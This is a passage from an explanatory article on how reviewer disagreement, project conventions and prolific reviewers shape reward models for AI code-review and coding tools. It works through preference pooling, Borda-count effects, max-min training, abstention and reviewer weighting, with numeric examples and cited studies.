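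The sample is also selective. CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in these repositories, and only 9% got a reply. Developers may have silently followed or ignored many of the others. Because the comments came from a tool, the figures may not apply to human reviewers, who are more likely to know a project's conventions and may be harder to dismiss.

Misalignment's share of rejections rose by roughly 7.5 percentage points over the 25 months of data. Lin and colleagues conclude that CodeRabbit was becoming more technically proficient but still had trouble adapting to developers' intentions. However, rejections became less common over the same period, so if both trends were steady, misaligned comments stayed at around 23% or 24% of all comments. The tool seems to have made fewer mistakes without getting noticeably better or worse at matching what developers wanted.

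### How much different repositories accept

Projects also differ in how readily they merge anything at all. The main analysis in *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,105 closed pull requests in which AI agents tried to make software faster. The projects merged 57% of them, but the rate depended heavily on how each repository had treated earlier pull requests from agents:

| Share of earlier agent pull requests merged | Pull requests in the analysis | Share merged |
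|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and about 90% | 521 | 57% |
| More than about 90% | 255 | 84% |

The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the size of the change and other features. Each extra 10 percentage points in the earlier merge rate multiplied the odds of a merge by 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The type of inefficiency, the presence of tests and any attached speed measurement had no detectable effect in the full model.

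A high merge rate may reflect a lack of independent review rather than reviewers who are easy to please. With some agents, the person who runs the agent also opens the pull request and usually merges it. Repositories that merged more than 91% of their other agent pull requests also merged 96% of the fixes by OpenAI's Codex, 97% of those without review by a second person. A repository with a very low merge rate may have a policy of refusing nearly all agent work.

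*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* handles these differences with a random intercept, the separate baseline for each repository mentioned earlier. For pull request $i$ in repository $j$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{merged}_{ij})}{1-P(\text{merged}_{ij})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{agent}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{period}_{ij} + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

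The left side is the log of the odds of a merge. The intercept $u_j$ raises or lowers those odds for every pull request in repository $j$, and the model assumes that these shifts follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_u^2$. A large variance would mean that repositories differ a lot, but the paper's results on merging don't include an estimate of it. For example, if $\sigma_u$ were 1, an agent whose pull requests have a 65% chance of being merged in an average repository would have a 41% chance in a repository one standard deviation below average and an 83% chance in one that is one standard deviation above.

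The adjustment changes the ranking of the agents. In the raw counts, repositories merged 91% of pull requests by Codex and 79% of those by Anthropic's Claude Code. In the model's estimates for an average repository, the rates are 74% for Codex and 84% for Claude Code, though this difference is not statistically significant. Codex probably ranks higher in the raw counts because many of its pull requests went to repositories that merge almost everything.

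### Strictness and convention

Strictness is how much a project accepts, and convention is what it accepts. A random intercept represents only strictness. In the earlier example, leaving taste aside, a null check scored 4 if it reported errors in the project's preferred way (exceptions in P, error values in Q) and 2 otherwise. Now give each project a bar, and let the log-odds of a merge be the score minus the bar. Add a project R that shares P's conventions but has a higher bar:

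| Project | Bar | Merges with exception | Merges with error value | Overall, equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Q | 3 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| R | 5 | 27% | 5% | 16% |

Projects P and Q have the same merge rate but opposite preferences. Projects P and R always agree about which version is better, but they have very different merge rates.

Task difficulty can also hide a project's strictness. Suppose 90% of R's pull requests correct spelling mistakes, and these score 8. R merges 95% of them, so its overall merge rate rises to 87%. R now looks more lenient than P, even though it is less likely than P to merge any given change.

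*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that pull requests about automated builds, dependencies and typos generally had merge rates above 80%, while those that connected software to language models had much lower or more erratic rates. The random-intercept model has no term for the type of task, so it would give a higher baseline to a repository that mostly receives easy tasks.

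How a developer should deal with differences in strictness depends on the form of the training data. In a preference pair, both versions usually come from the same project, so its strictness doesn't affect which one is preferred. Its conventions still can if the two versions handle errors differently. Merge decisions aren't paired in this way, so a model trained on decisions from many projects can learn to favour whatever code is common in lenient projects, whether or not anyone there preferred it. Using a separate baseline for each project reduces this problem but doesn't account for conventions.

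*Merged, Not Measured* gives some evidence that strictness affects how much a merge decision reveals about the code. Merged fixes tended to replace existing code, while rejected ones more often only added to it. The difference was clear in repositories that merged a middling share of agent work. The researchers could not detect it in the strictest group, but that group was small and the estimate pointed in the same direction. When a project rejects or merges nearly everything, its decisions reveal little about which changes it prefers.

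The preference for replacing code wasn't uniform either. In 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes, the merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed than the rejected ones did. In 23, they deleted a smaller share. Some of those 23 may have had different standards, but many repositories contributed only a few fixes, so chance could explain much of the split. A developer who wants to learn each project's conventions from its merge decisions has the same shortage of data, which is the main reason to consider partial pooling.

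## Combining all reviewers' judgments into one reward

The simplest way to handle a shortage of data in each project is to pool all reviewers' judgments. This works for the null check, which both P and Q want. But the resulting way of reporting errors depends on which project supplied more data and how hard the developer optimises the reward.

### From a majority to near-certainty

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts preferences from score differences, a developer minimises this loss over all the comparisons:

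$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

A comparison adds little to the loss if the version the reviewer chose already scores much higher than the other version, and a lot if it scores lower.

Suppose P supplied 80% of the judgments on exceptions against error values, and every reviewer follows their own project's convention. Then 80% of the pooled judgments favour exceptions. If $d$ is the exception's lead over the error value, the average loss is

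$$-0.8\log\sigma(d) - 0.2\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, so the fitted gap is $d = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

The reward describes a reviewer who chooses the exception four times out of five, but no actual reviewer does this, since P's reviewers always choose it and Q's never do. The gap between the two scores would be the same if every reviewer in both projects mildly preferred exceptions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

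The developer then trains the coding model to score well on this reward, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of an exception against an error value become

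$$\text{starting odds} \times e^{d/\beta} = \text{starting odds} \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model uses both styles equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 1,048,576 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Even a slim majority grows into a strong habit:

| Share of judgments favouring exceptions | Model's use of exceptions, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
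| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

With the 80% majority, the model uses the wrong style in Q four times out of five at $\beta = 1$ and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$. More data from the same mix of projects wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect fit.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training, which real training usually doesn't reach. But a $\beta$ of 0.1 is realistic. *CRScore++* (Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé, 2025) used it to train code-review models with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model and has the same ideal solution.

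Some training methods also discard the size of the gap between rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several outputs for one task, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the outputs use exceptions and half use error values, the style with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap between them was 1.39 or 0.2.

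In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model trained on pooled preferences predicts a minority's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposing preferences for chatbot answers, trained one reward model on the combined data, and varied the ratio between the groups. For the group that became the minority, accuracy fell from 70% with equal numbers to 49% at 2 to 1 and 42% at 10 to 1, while accuracy for the other group rose from 67% to 72%. Below 50%, the reward model contradicted the minority more often than it agreed with them.

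### The voting rule inside the reward

With only two options, the pooled reward favours whichever has more votes. With three or more, it can favour an option that loses a direct vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference learning with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option:

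$$r(a) > r(b) \iff \mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can give each option any score. The loss also includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to an option's score can improve the fit, so the option's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

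An example with three versions of the fix shows how this can override a majority. Version A raises an exception, version B returns an error value with a message explaining what went wrong, and version C returns an error value without a message. P's reviewers now make up 55% of the pool and rank the versions A, B, C. Q's reviewers make up the other 45% and rank them B, C, A.

| Version | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
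|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exception | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: error value, message | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C: error value, no message | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority of reviewers prefer A to B. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average. The fitted reward for B is about 0.53 points higher than for A, which corresponds to 63% of reviewers preferring B to A, when only 45% do. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model would choose B about 200 times as often as A.

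The option with the broadest support is wrong for P. Choosing it can be sensible for a committee that has to settle on one answer, but P and Q don't have to share an answer.

Borda count also ignores how strongly reviewers prefer one option to another. Suppose Q's build settings turn exceptions off, so A doesn't compile there, while P's reviewers find A only slightly tidier. Each comparison counts as one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which option has the higher average value to people. They also note that Borda count can give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

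### When some pairs are missing

In data mined from code review, a pair of versions usually exists only if an author revised one into the other, so the compared pairs aren't uniformly random. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the Borda ranking becomes ambiguous when some pairs are missing.

With the same reviewers and the same opinions, leaving out one pair can change the winner:

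| Pairs in the data | Ranking by the fitted reward |
|---|---|
| A–B, A–C and B–C | B, A, C |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| A–B and A–C | A, then B and C tied |
| A–C and B–C | B, A, C |

When only two pairs are present, the reward can match both because no third comparison conflicts with them. In the second row, it reproduces the 55% majority for A over B. In the third, B and C receive the same reward because reviewers choose A over B as often as A over C, even though every reviewer would choose B over C.

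The winner also depends on how common each version is among the candidates. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for pairs drawn from any distribution of candidates, with the Borda count weighted by that distribution. If A and B are equally common, B wins when C makes up more than 10% of the candidates, and A wins when C makes up less. A coding agent that often omits the error message could therefore make the reward favor error values instead of exceptions, even if no reviewer changes their mind.

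Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, as researchers often do, changes the voting rule and can also change the winner, even if the developer only meant to clean the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes, which is the Copeland rule. A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%, so A comes first.

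### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy keeps a single reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each change. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide range is a sign of hidden context, such as the project.

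Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a chatbot dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the input didn't identify which criterion they had used. When the model predicted means and standard deviations, the visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure correctly indicated that the input was missing information that affected the judgments.

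They then ranked answers cautiously, by a score near the bottom of each range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version that used a fixed set of scores. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

Caution helped there because the safe answers were less divisive than the harmful ones. In the running example, the two styles are equally divisive. As before, a project's preferred style scores 4 and the other scores 2. If 80% of the judgments come from P, the exception averages 3.6 and the error value 2.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting any multiple of the standard deviation from both averages leaves the exception 1.2 points ahead. Using the lowest score in each range gives both styles a 2, so the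 model has no reason to choose either.

The reward model's ranges alone also don't show whether a disagreement comes from different conventions or from taste. Ana and Ben's disagreement about the helper function, which is a matter of taste, widens the range too, though less. A developer could tell the two apart by looking into the cases with wide ranges.

**Learning the ranges.** Pairwise data can't fully determine the ranges. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. They fix this by adding two labels for individual responses, indicating whether each one passes a low and a high bar for quality. A review's decision to approve or request changes might provide a similar label, although each project sets its own bar.

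A single bell curve also has the wrong shape for this kind of disagreement, because it would put the most likely score for an exception near 3.6, which neither project gives. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people's helpfulness ratings for the same chatbot answer fell into separate clusters in 28% of cases. Its reward model, which can represent several clusters, produced more than one for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate clusters in the model's output are therefore weak evidence of a real split.

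### Leaving out contested cases

If the range is wide, a developer can have the reward model abstain. Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions their model was least certain about and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points on one benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, but by only 1 point, from 69.4% to 70.4%, on a set of Python programming problems.

Abstention is also possible during training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical questions, with two AI judges scoring each answer against a list of criteria. The model scored 0.307 on a health benchmark when trained on the average of the judges' scores, and 0.338 when trained with the better judge alone. They then neutralised the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges differed most by giving each the average reward of the other answers to the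 same question. This raised the score to 0.347. The gain over the better judge is small, but the result suggests that averaging strong disagreements can do more harm than ignoring them.

Abstaining is right for Ana and Ben's disagreement. P has no rule about helper functions, so the reward shouldn't push the model either way. Plain pooling also avoids pushing the model if the two supply equal numbers of judgments, because the fitted gap is then zero. But if Ana supplies 55% of them, the model writes the helper functions she prefers 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier table.

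For projects P and Q, abstaining only prevents the model from learning the majority's style. The model still uses each style as often as it did before training, so if it started with an even split between the two styles, it uses the wrong one half the time in both projects.

Abstention can also discard judgments that everyone shares. Suppose judges from P and Q score on a five-point scale. Both give 1 to a version without the null check, while a version with the check gets 5 from one judge and 3 from the other. That gap is half the scale's range, above the 30% threshold that Liu and colleagues used in their medical experiment. Their rule would neutralise every version with a null check, so the model would learn nothing about the fault. The developer can avoid this by abstaining on comparisons instead of whole outputs, because the judges agree that either fix is better than none and disagree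 only about which fix is better.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training one model for whichever group it currently serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. If nobody knows the groups in advance, the algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models and repeats. The coding model still has one objective, but the reward stage now has several models and requires data that show which judgments came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden groups, and states that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons from each person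 are enough under certain conditions. Either way, deleting reviewers' identities from the data makes this method much harder to use.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, whereas the max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Unlike those users' wishes, P's and Q's conflict. If the model raises an exception with probability $p$, P's average score is $2+2p$ and Q's is $4-2p$. The lower of the two is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the best max-min model raises an exception at random half the time.

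| Method | Wrong style in P | Wrong style in Q | Wrong overall, if 80% of tasks are in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 20% |
| Abstaining | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Max-min and abstention treat the projects equally, but they make more mistakes overall than the pooled reward. No method that ignores the project can do better than 20% here, since it has to use the same mix of styles for both projects.

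Max-min also has to compare scores between groups, but Bradley–Terry fitting determines only the differences between scores within each group. Adding a point to all of P's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but it makes P look better off and lowers the best share of exceptions from 50% to 25%. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero. If each reviewer counts as a group, a reviewer who scores everything harshly could end up determining the model's behavior.

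Max-min training also has difficulty with small groups, because they supply too little data to learn their rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that max-min training served both groups comparably well only when the minority was at least about 20%. The paper's alternative is a form of partial pooling that learns a set of features from everyone's judgments and gives each group its own weights on them. It improved win rates by up to 20% over the original method. This would estimate what Q's reviewers want more accurately, but the max-min objective would still compromise between Q and P.

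### What pooling does well

These failures involve conflicting preferences, but reviewers agree on much of what they object to. When developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments, the most common reason was that the reported problem did not exist. A model can learn to avoid such false alarms from any project.

Pooling makes the estimate more precise for a fault that all projects treat alike. Suppose reviewers everywhere prefer a certain fix 80% of the time, and the other 20% of their choices are oversights. With 25 comparisons from one project, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Pooling 2,500 comparisons reduces it to 0.8 points. The error in a small project's own estimate may be larger than any real difference between that project and the others.

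Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result that supports pooling. If hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option, then under mild conditions the learned reward ranks the options by their average value to people. A tired reviewer's mistakes may come close to this kind of variation, but a convention does not, because it systematically raises one option and lowers another.

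Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank two options in the opposite order to annotators even when all of them agree. The model has to fit all its comparisons with the same parameters, so more influential comparisons can override a unanimous one. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in trained reward models.

### Atlassian's comment classifier

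Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, has described a pooled system in everyday use. Its code reviewer uses a language model to draft comments on pull requests and a smaller classifier to select which ones to post. The classifier's input is only the comment's text, without the code or the repository's name. Atlassian trained it to predict "code resolution", meaning that the author later changed the line the comment was attached to.

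The first version learned from about 10,000 comments in a limited set of Atlassian's repositories, where authors resolved about 40% of the comments it let through. When the company extended the tool to all its internal repositories, the rate dropped to about 33%. Atlassian retrained the classifier on about 53,000 comments from the wider set, and the rate returned to about 40%. The company reports a rate of about 45% for human reviewers' comments.

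The drop is consistent with the first repositories' preferences not fully carrying over. The recovery shows that a pooled model can adapt without being given the project's identity, provided its data cover the projects it serves. But the new training set was larger and more varied, and Atlassian didn't test the two changes separately. All the repositories also belonged to one company, whose teams may share more conventions than unrelated projects do.

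An overall rate can also hide a project on which the classifier performs badly. A rate of 45% on four-fifths of the comments and 20% on the rest averages to 40%. Atlassian doesn't report rates for individual repositories, but it says that results were even better for its more than 400 external customers than internally, which suggests that much of what the classifier learned also applies elsewhere. The measure is imprecise, since an author may change a line for reasons unrelated to the comment.

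### One reviewer's comment or a tool's checks

Developers who train models to write review comments also have to decide whose judgment the reward should represent. CoRAL, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues built, rewards the model for matching one reviewer's comment or the edit that followed it. The data came from 176,616 rounds of review in public projects, and the model saw the code change but not the project's rules. If a reviewer in P wrote "raise an exception here", a suggestion to return an error value would get a lower similarity score, even if the code looked just like code from Q.

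The researchers scored each generated comment from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the human comment. The median score was 7.05 before reinforcement learning, 7.68 after training with a reward for similarity of meaning, and 8.67 with the better of two rewards based on the edits. Training helped, but the test compared each output with the same single human comment, so a different comment got no credit even if another reviewer would have welcomed it.

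CRScore++ takes its training signal from code-analysis tools and the language model GPT-4o mini. Kapadnis and colleagues checked each code change with a linter, which flags likely errors and breaches of style, and a detector of "code smells" such as overlong functions. GPT-4o mini used the results to write example reviews, and a smaller model learned from them. GPT-4o mini then scored 20 candidate reviews for each of 5,000 changes, and the smaller model trained on pairs of reviews whose scores clearly differed.

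Training raised the score of the larger of the two models for covering the relevant issues from 0.41 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the same model on human comments from public projects instead lowered the score to 0.12. The first training used only Python, but the resulting model scored 0.67 on Java and 0.65 on JavaScript, which suggests that it learned something about code quality that carries over between languages.

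The comparison with human comments is weaker evidence against training on them than it appears. GPT-4o mini also did the final scoring, using its own list of issues that a review should cover. A human comment often raises a single point, so a model that imitates such comments will score badly on coverage even if the point is good. Human raters confirmed that the tool-trained models covered more than the untrained ones, but they did not rate the model trained on human comments.

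Tool checks don't copy Ana's or Ben's taste, and they can catch some of the faults that matter in both P and Q. But they don't settle the conflict over exceptions. A linter's rules are also conventions, chosen by the linter's developers unless a project changes the settings. A reward that uses the same settings everywhere applies those conventions to every project.

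## How one prolific or senior reviewer can dominate training

A pooled reward follows the majority of judgments, and one person can supply that majority. In the earlier example, Ana supplied only 55% of the comparisons about helper functions, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the model wrote helper functions 88% of the time. Reviewers' contributions in real projects are much more unequal.

### Routes to a large share

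A reviewer's influence share is the fraction of the total training weight that comes from that reviewer's judgments. It depends on how many comments the reviewer writes and on which projects the model's developer chooses. If half of the training data comes from one project, and one person wrote 30% of that project's comments, that person has an influence share of 15%. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, by Lin and colleagues, used training data from 519 repositories, all among GitHub's 10,000 most-starred and each with more than 2,500 pull requests. People who review only for smaller or less popular projects had no influence on that model.

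Counting comments understates the influence of a reviewer who can veto patches. If eight reviewers approve a patch and a core member blocks it, the core member has cast only one of nine votes, but a developer who trains a model on final decisions labels the patch 0, for rejected. Patch authors who expect a veto may also stop proposing such changes, so the disagreement never appears in the data.

Developers can also increase a senior reviewer's influence on purpose, by giving experienced people's comments extra weight in training.

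### How concentrated review work is

Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, measured who did the reviewing in five large open-source projects with more than 80,000 reviews between them:

| Project | Share of reviews by the busiest 20% of reviewers | Reviews per month, median reviewer | Reviews per month, 95th percentile |
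|---|---|---|---|
| CoreFX | 82% | 2 | 28 |
| CoreCLR | 75% | 2 | 25 |
| Roslyn | 76% | 4 | 51 |
| Rust | 84% | 2 | 34 |
| Kubernetes | 82% | 3 | 37 |

In Rust, 1.5% of the developers did 25% of the work. Tools that suggest reviewers could make this worse. In one simulation, a tool that favoured people who had reviewed the same files before gave that 1.5% of developers 59% of Rust's reviews. Another simulated tool, which considered workload and the risk of people leaving, lowered a standard measure of inequality by 12% on average without reducing expertise. Spreading reviews this way also produces more balanced training data, but few developers of coding models can influence how other people's projects assign reviewers.

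Reviewing is probably concentrated in fewer people in smaller projects. In Lin and colleagues' training data, the average comment came from someone who had reviewed 21% of the repository's closed pull requests up to then. In the repositories they set aside for validation and testing, which had between 1,500 and 2,500 pull requests, the figure was 31%. These are averages over comments, so reviewers who commented more have more weight.

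Whether one reviewer dominates also depends on how much of a project is counted. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, counted the "Reviewed-by" credits in the Linux kernel's commit messages, and the top reviewer had only 1.9% of them. But a kernel-wide count covers thousands of people who mostly work on different things. *More development statistics*, a post that argues for separate figures for each subsystem, reports around 700 participants per release on the networking mailing list alone. For the next kernel, Kicinski (2026) reports in *netdev development stats for 7.1* that the top networking reviewer sent more than twice as many review messages as the second and over three times as many as the third.

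That top reviewer was Kicinski, who also wrote networking's 20-line limit on `guard()` and called it partly a personal invention. A prolific reviewer can thus write both review comments and a rule that other reviewers later cite. Deleting all of that person's comments from the training data would still leave the rule in other reviewers' comments.

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, falls between these cases. *Reviewed-by statistics for PostgreSQL commits in Q1 2026* (Borodin, 2026) lists one reviewer with 135 of 1,031 credits, or 13%, and the next with 56. A language model produced the count, and Borodin warned readers to check it by hand before using it. In the figures for all of 2025, a different reviewer ranked first with 8%, so the reviewer who dominates a dataset can depend on the months it covers.

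These credits are an imperfect guide to training influence because they show that someone reviewed a change that was merged, but omit how much they wrote and what they rejected. *Beyond Code Contributions* (2026) is even less direct, because it measured people's positions in a network of collaborators. It analysed more than 100,000 open-source contributors over 25 years and found that the top 1% held 30–40% of the influence. More usefully here, it found that reviewing predicted a central position better than writing code did.

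### Measuring and limiting the share

Let one reviewer write 600 of a project's 1,000 comments and eight others write 50 each. With raw counts, the prolific reviewer has an influence share of 60%. To summarise the whole distribution, a developer can calculate the effective number of reviewers from the shares $s_j$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The effective number of reviewers is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. It is 9 when nine people have equal shares and 1 when one person has everything. When one reviewer has a 60% share and eight others have 5% each, the sum is $0.6^2 + 8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.38$, so the effective number is about 2.6. By the same formula, PostgreSQL's 150 reviewers in early 2026 have an effective number of about 30.

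A developer can lower the share by changing how a reviewer's total weight grows with the number of comments, $n$:

| Total weight of a reviewer | Prolific reviewer's share | Effective number of reviewers | Comments' worth of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count, $n$ | 60% | 2.6 | 1,000 |
| Square root, $\sqrt{n}$ | 30% | 6.6 | 730 |
| Cap of 100 | 20% | 8.3 | 600 |
| Equal for everyone | 11% | 9 | 501 |

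Unequal weights make an average less precise. The last column expresses this loss as an equivalent number of equally weighted comments, calculated with the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each comment. When all nine reviewers agree, as on the null check, giving each reviewer equal weight wastes half the data. The cap in the table gives each of the 600 comments a sixth of the usual weight. Keeping 100 of them at random and deleting the rest would produce the same influence share but leave only 500 comments in total.

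How much protection this buys depends on what the other reviewers think. Suppose Ana is the prolific reviewer, P now has nine reviewers, and all of them bring up helper functions equally often in proportion to their comments. The table shows how often a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ would follow Ana's preference, if it started out using both styles equally:

| Weighting | The other eight all disagree with Ana | The other eight are split evenly |
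|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 98% | 99.9999% |
| Square root | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| Cap of 100 | 0.0001% | 98% |
| Equal for everyone | Almost 0% | 90% |

With raw counts, Ana outvotes eight colleagues. Any of the other rules prevents that, but under all of them Ana's preference can still decide what the model learns when the others are divided, because hard optimisation makes the model consistently favour a side that leads by only five people to four. To prevent this, the developer has to leave the question out of the reward unless one side has broad support, for example from at least two-thirds of the reviewers.

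The share should also be calculated separately for each project or topic. If P's 1,000 comments are part of a dataset of 50,000, Ana's overall influence share is only 1.2%, but she still supplies 60% of the evidence on any question that comes up only in P.

### Extra weight for experience

Some developers would want to raise Ana's share. Lin and colleagues argue that experienced reviewers write better comments and that a model should learn more from them. They first measured each reviewer's ownership of the code in two ways:

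$$\text{ACO} = \frac{\text{commits by the reviewer}}{\text{all commits}} \qquad \text{RSO} = \frac{\text{closed pull requests the reviewer commented on}}{\text{all closed pull requests}}$$

ACO stands for authoring code ownership and RSO for review-specific ownership. Both run from 0 to 1 and use only activity from before the comment. The researchers calculated them for the whole repository, the top-level directory and the folder containing the changed file, using the histories of 826 GitHub repositories.

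Their experience-aware loss function multiplies the usual loss for a comment by a weight $\omega$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega \sum_{t=1}^{k} -\log P(w_t \mid c, w_{<t}), \qquad \omega = e^{1+\text{ownership}}$$

Here $c$ is the code change, $w_t$ is the next token (a word or part of one) in the reviewer's comment, $w_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $k$ is the comment's length. The ownership in the exponent can be ACO, RSO, their average or the larger of the two. The researchers trained 12 models, one for each combination of the four ownership choices and three levels of the codebase.

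The 1 in the exponent multiplies every weight by the same amount, so it doesn't affect anyone's influence share. Since ownership can't exceed 1, the heaviest possible comment counts $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as much as the lightest. Applying the formula to the example requires an assumption, because ownership depends on pull requests and the example gives only comments. Suppose the prolific reviewer has commented on 60% of P's closed pull requests and each of the others on 5%. The weights are then

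$$e^{1.6} \approx 4.95 \quad \text{and} \quad e^{1.05} \approx 2.86$$

so each of the prolific reviewer's comments counts 1.73 times as much as a colleague's. The influence share rises from 60% to 72%, and the effective number of reviewers falls from 2.6 to 1.9. Most of the imbalance still comes from the number of comments, since the prolific reviewer wrote 12 times as many as each colleague.

Longer comments also increase a reviewer's influence, because the formula sums over tokens. Unless the training code averages over length, a 40-token comment contributes about twice as much as a 20-token one. If Ana's comments were twice as long as everyone else's, Ana's share would be 75% before any weighting for experience.

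Two of the researchers judged the models' comments on 100 code changes from the test set, without knowing which model had written them. The original model, trained with equal weights, wrote 42 comments that applied to the change and 7 about functional issues, such as logical errors. Of the weighted models, the one that used ACO at the level of top-level directories wrote the most applicable comments, 54 (29% more than the original), and 12 about functional issues. The model that used the average of ACO and RSO for the folder wrote 46 applicable comments and 16 about functional issues (129% more than the original).

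The gains are less certain than they look from the percentages. With 12 models tested on the same 100 changes, the best score is probably partly luck, and the increase from 42 to 54 only just passes the paper's test for statistical significance. One of the 12 did worse than the original, with 37. The results for RSO are more convincing because all three models that used it wrote 52 or 53 applicable comments.

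The study measured the quality of comments, so it provides no evidence about whether one person's taste spread to the model. To find out, the researchers would have had to identify the habits of the most heavily weighted reviewers and check whether the model picked them up. The weighted models did include code snippets in their comments more often, which the paper describes as something experienced reviewers do to guide newcomers. This shows that weighting can transmit a way of reviewing. Developers probably welcome this habit, but training could pass on an unwelcome one in the same way.

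The best argument for giving experts more weight in training is that they notice things others miss. Before training, Lin and colleagues compared 88 comments by very experienced reviewers with 88 by reviewers who had no previous record in the project. The experienced reviewers gave explanations more often, by 34 percentage points, and focused more on functional defects and missing validation, while the newcomers wrote more about names and formatting. A model will therefore find more bugs by imitating the experienced reviewers. Weighting every reviewer equally would give a newcomer's only comment the same total influence as a maintainer's years of work.

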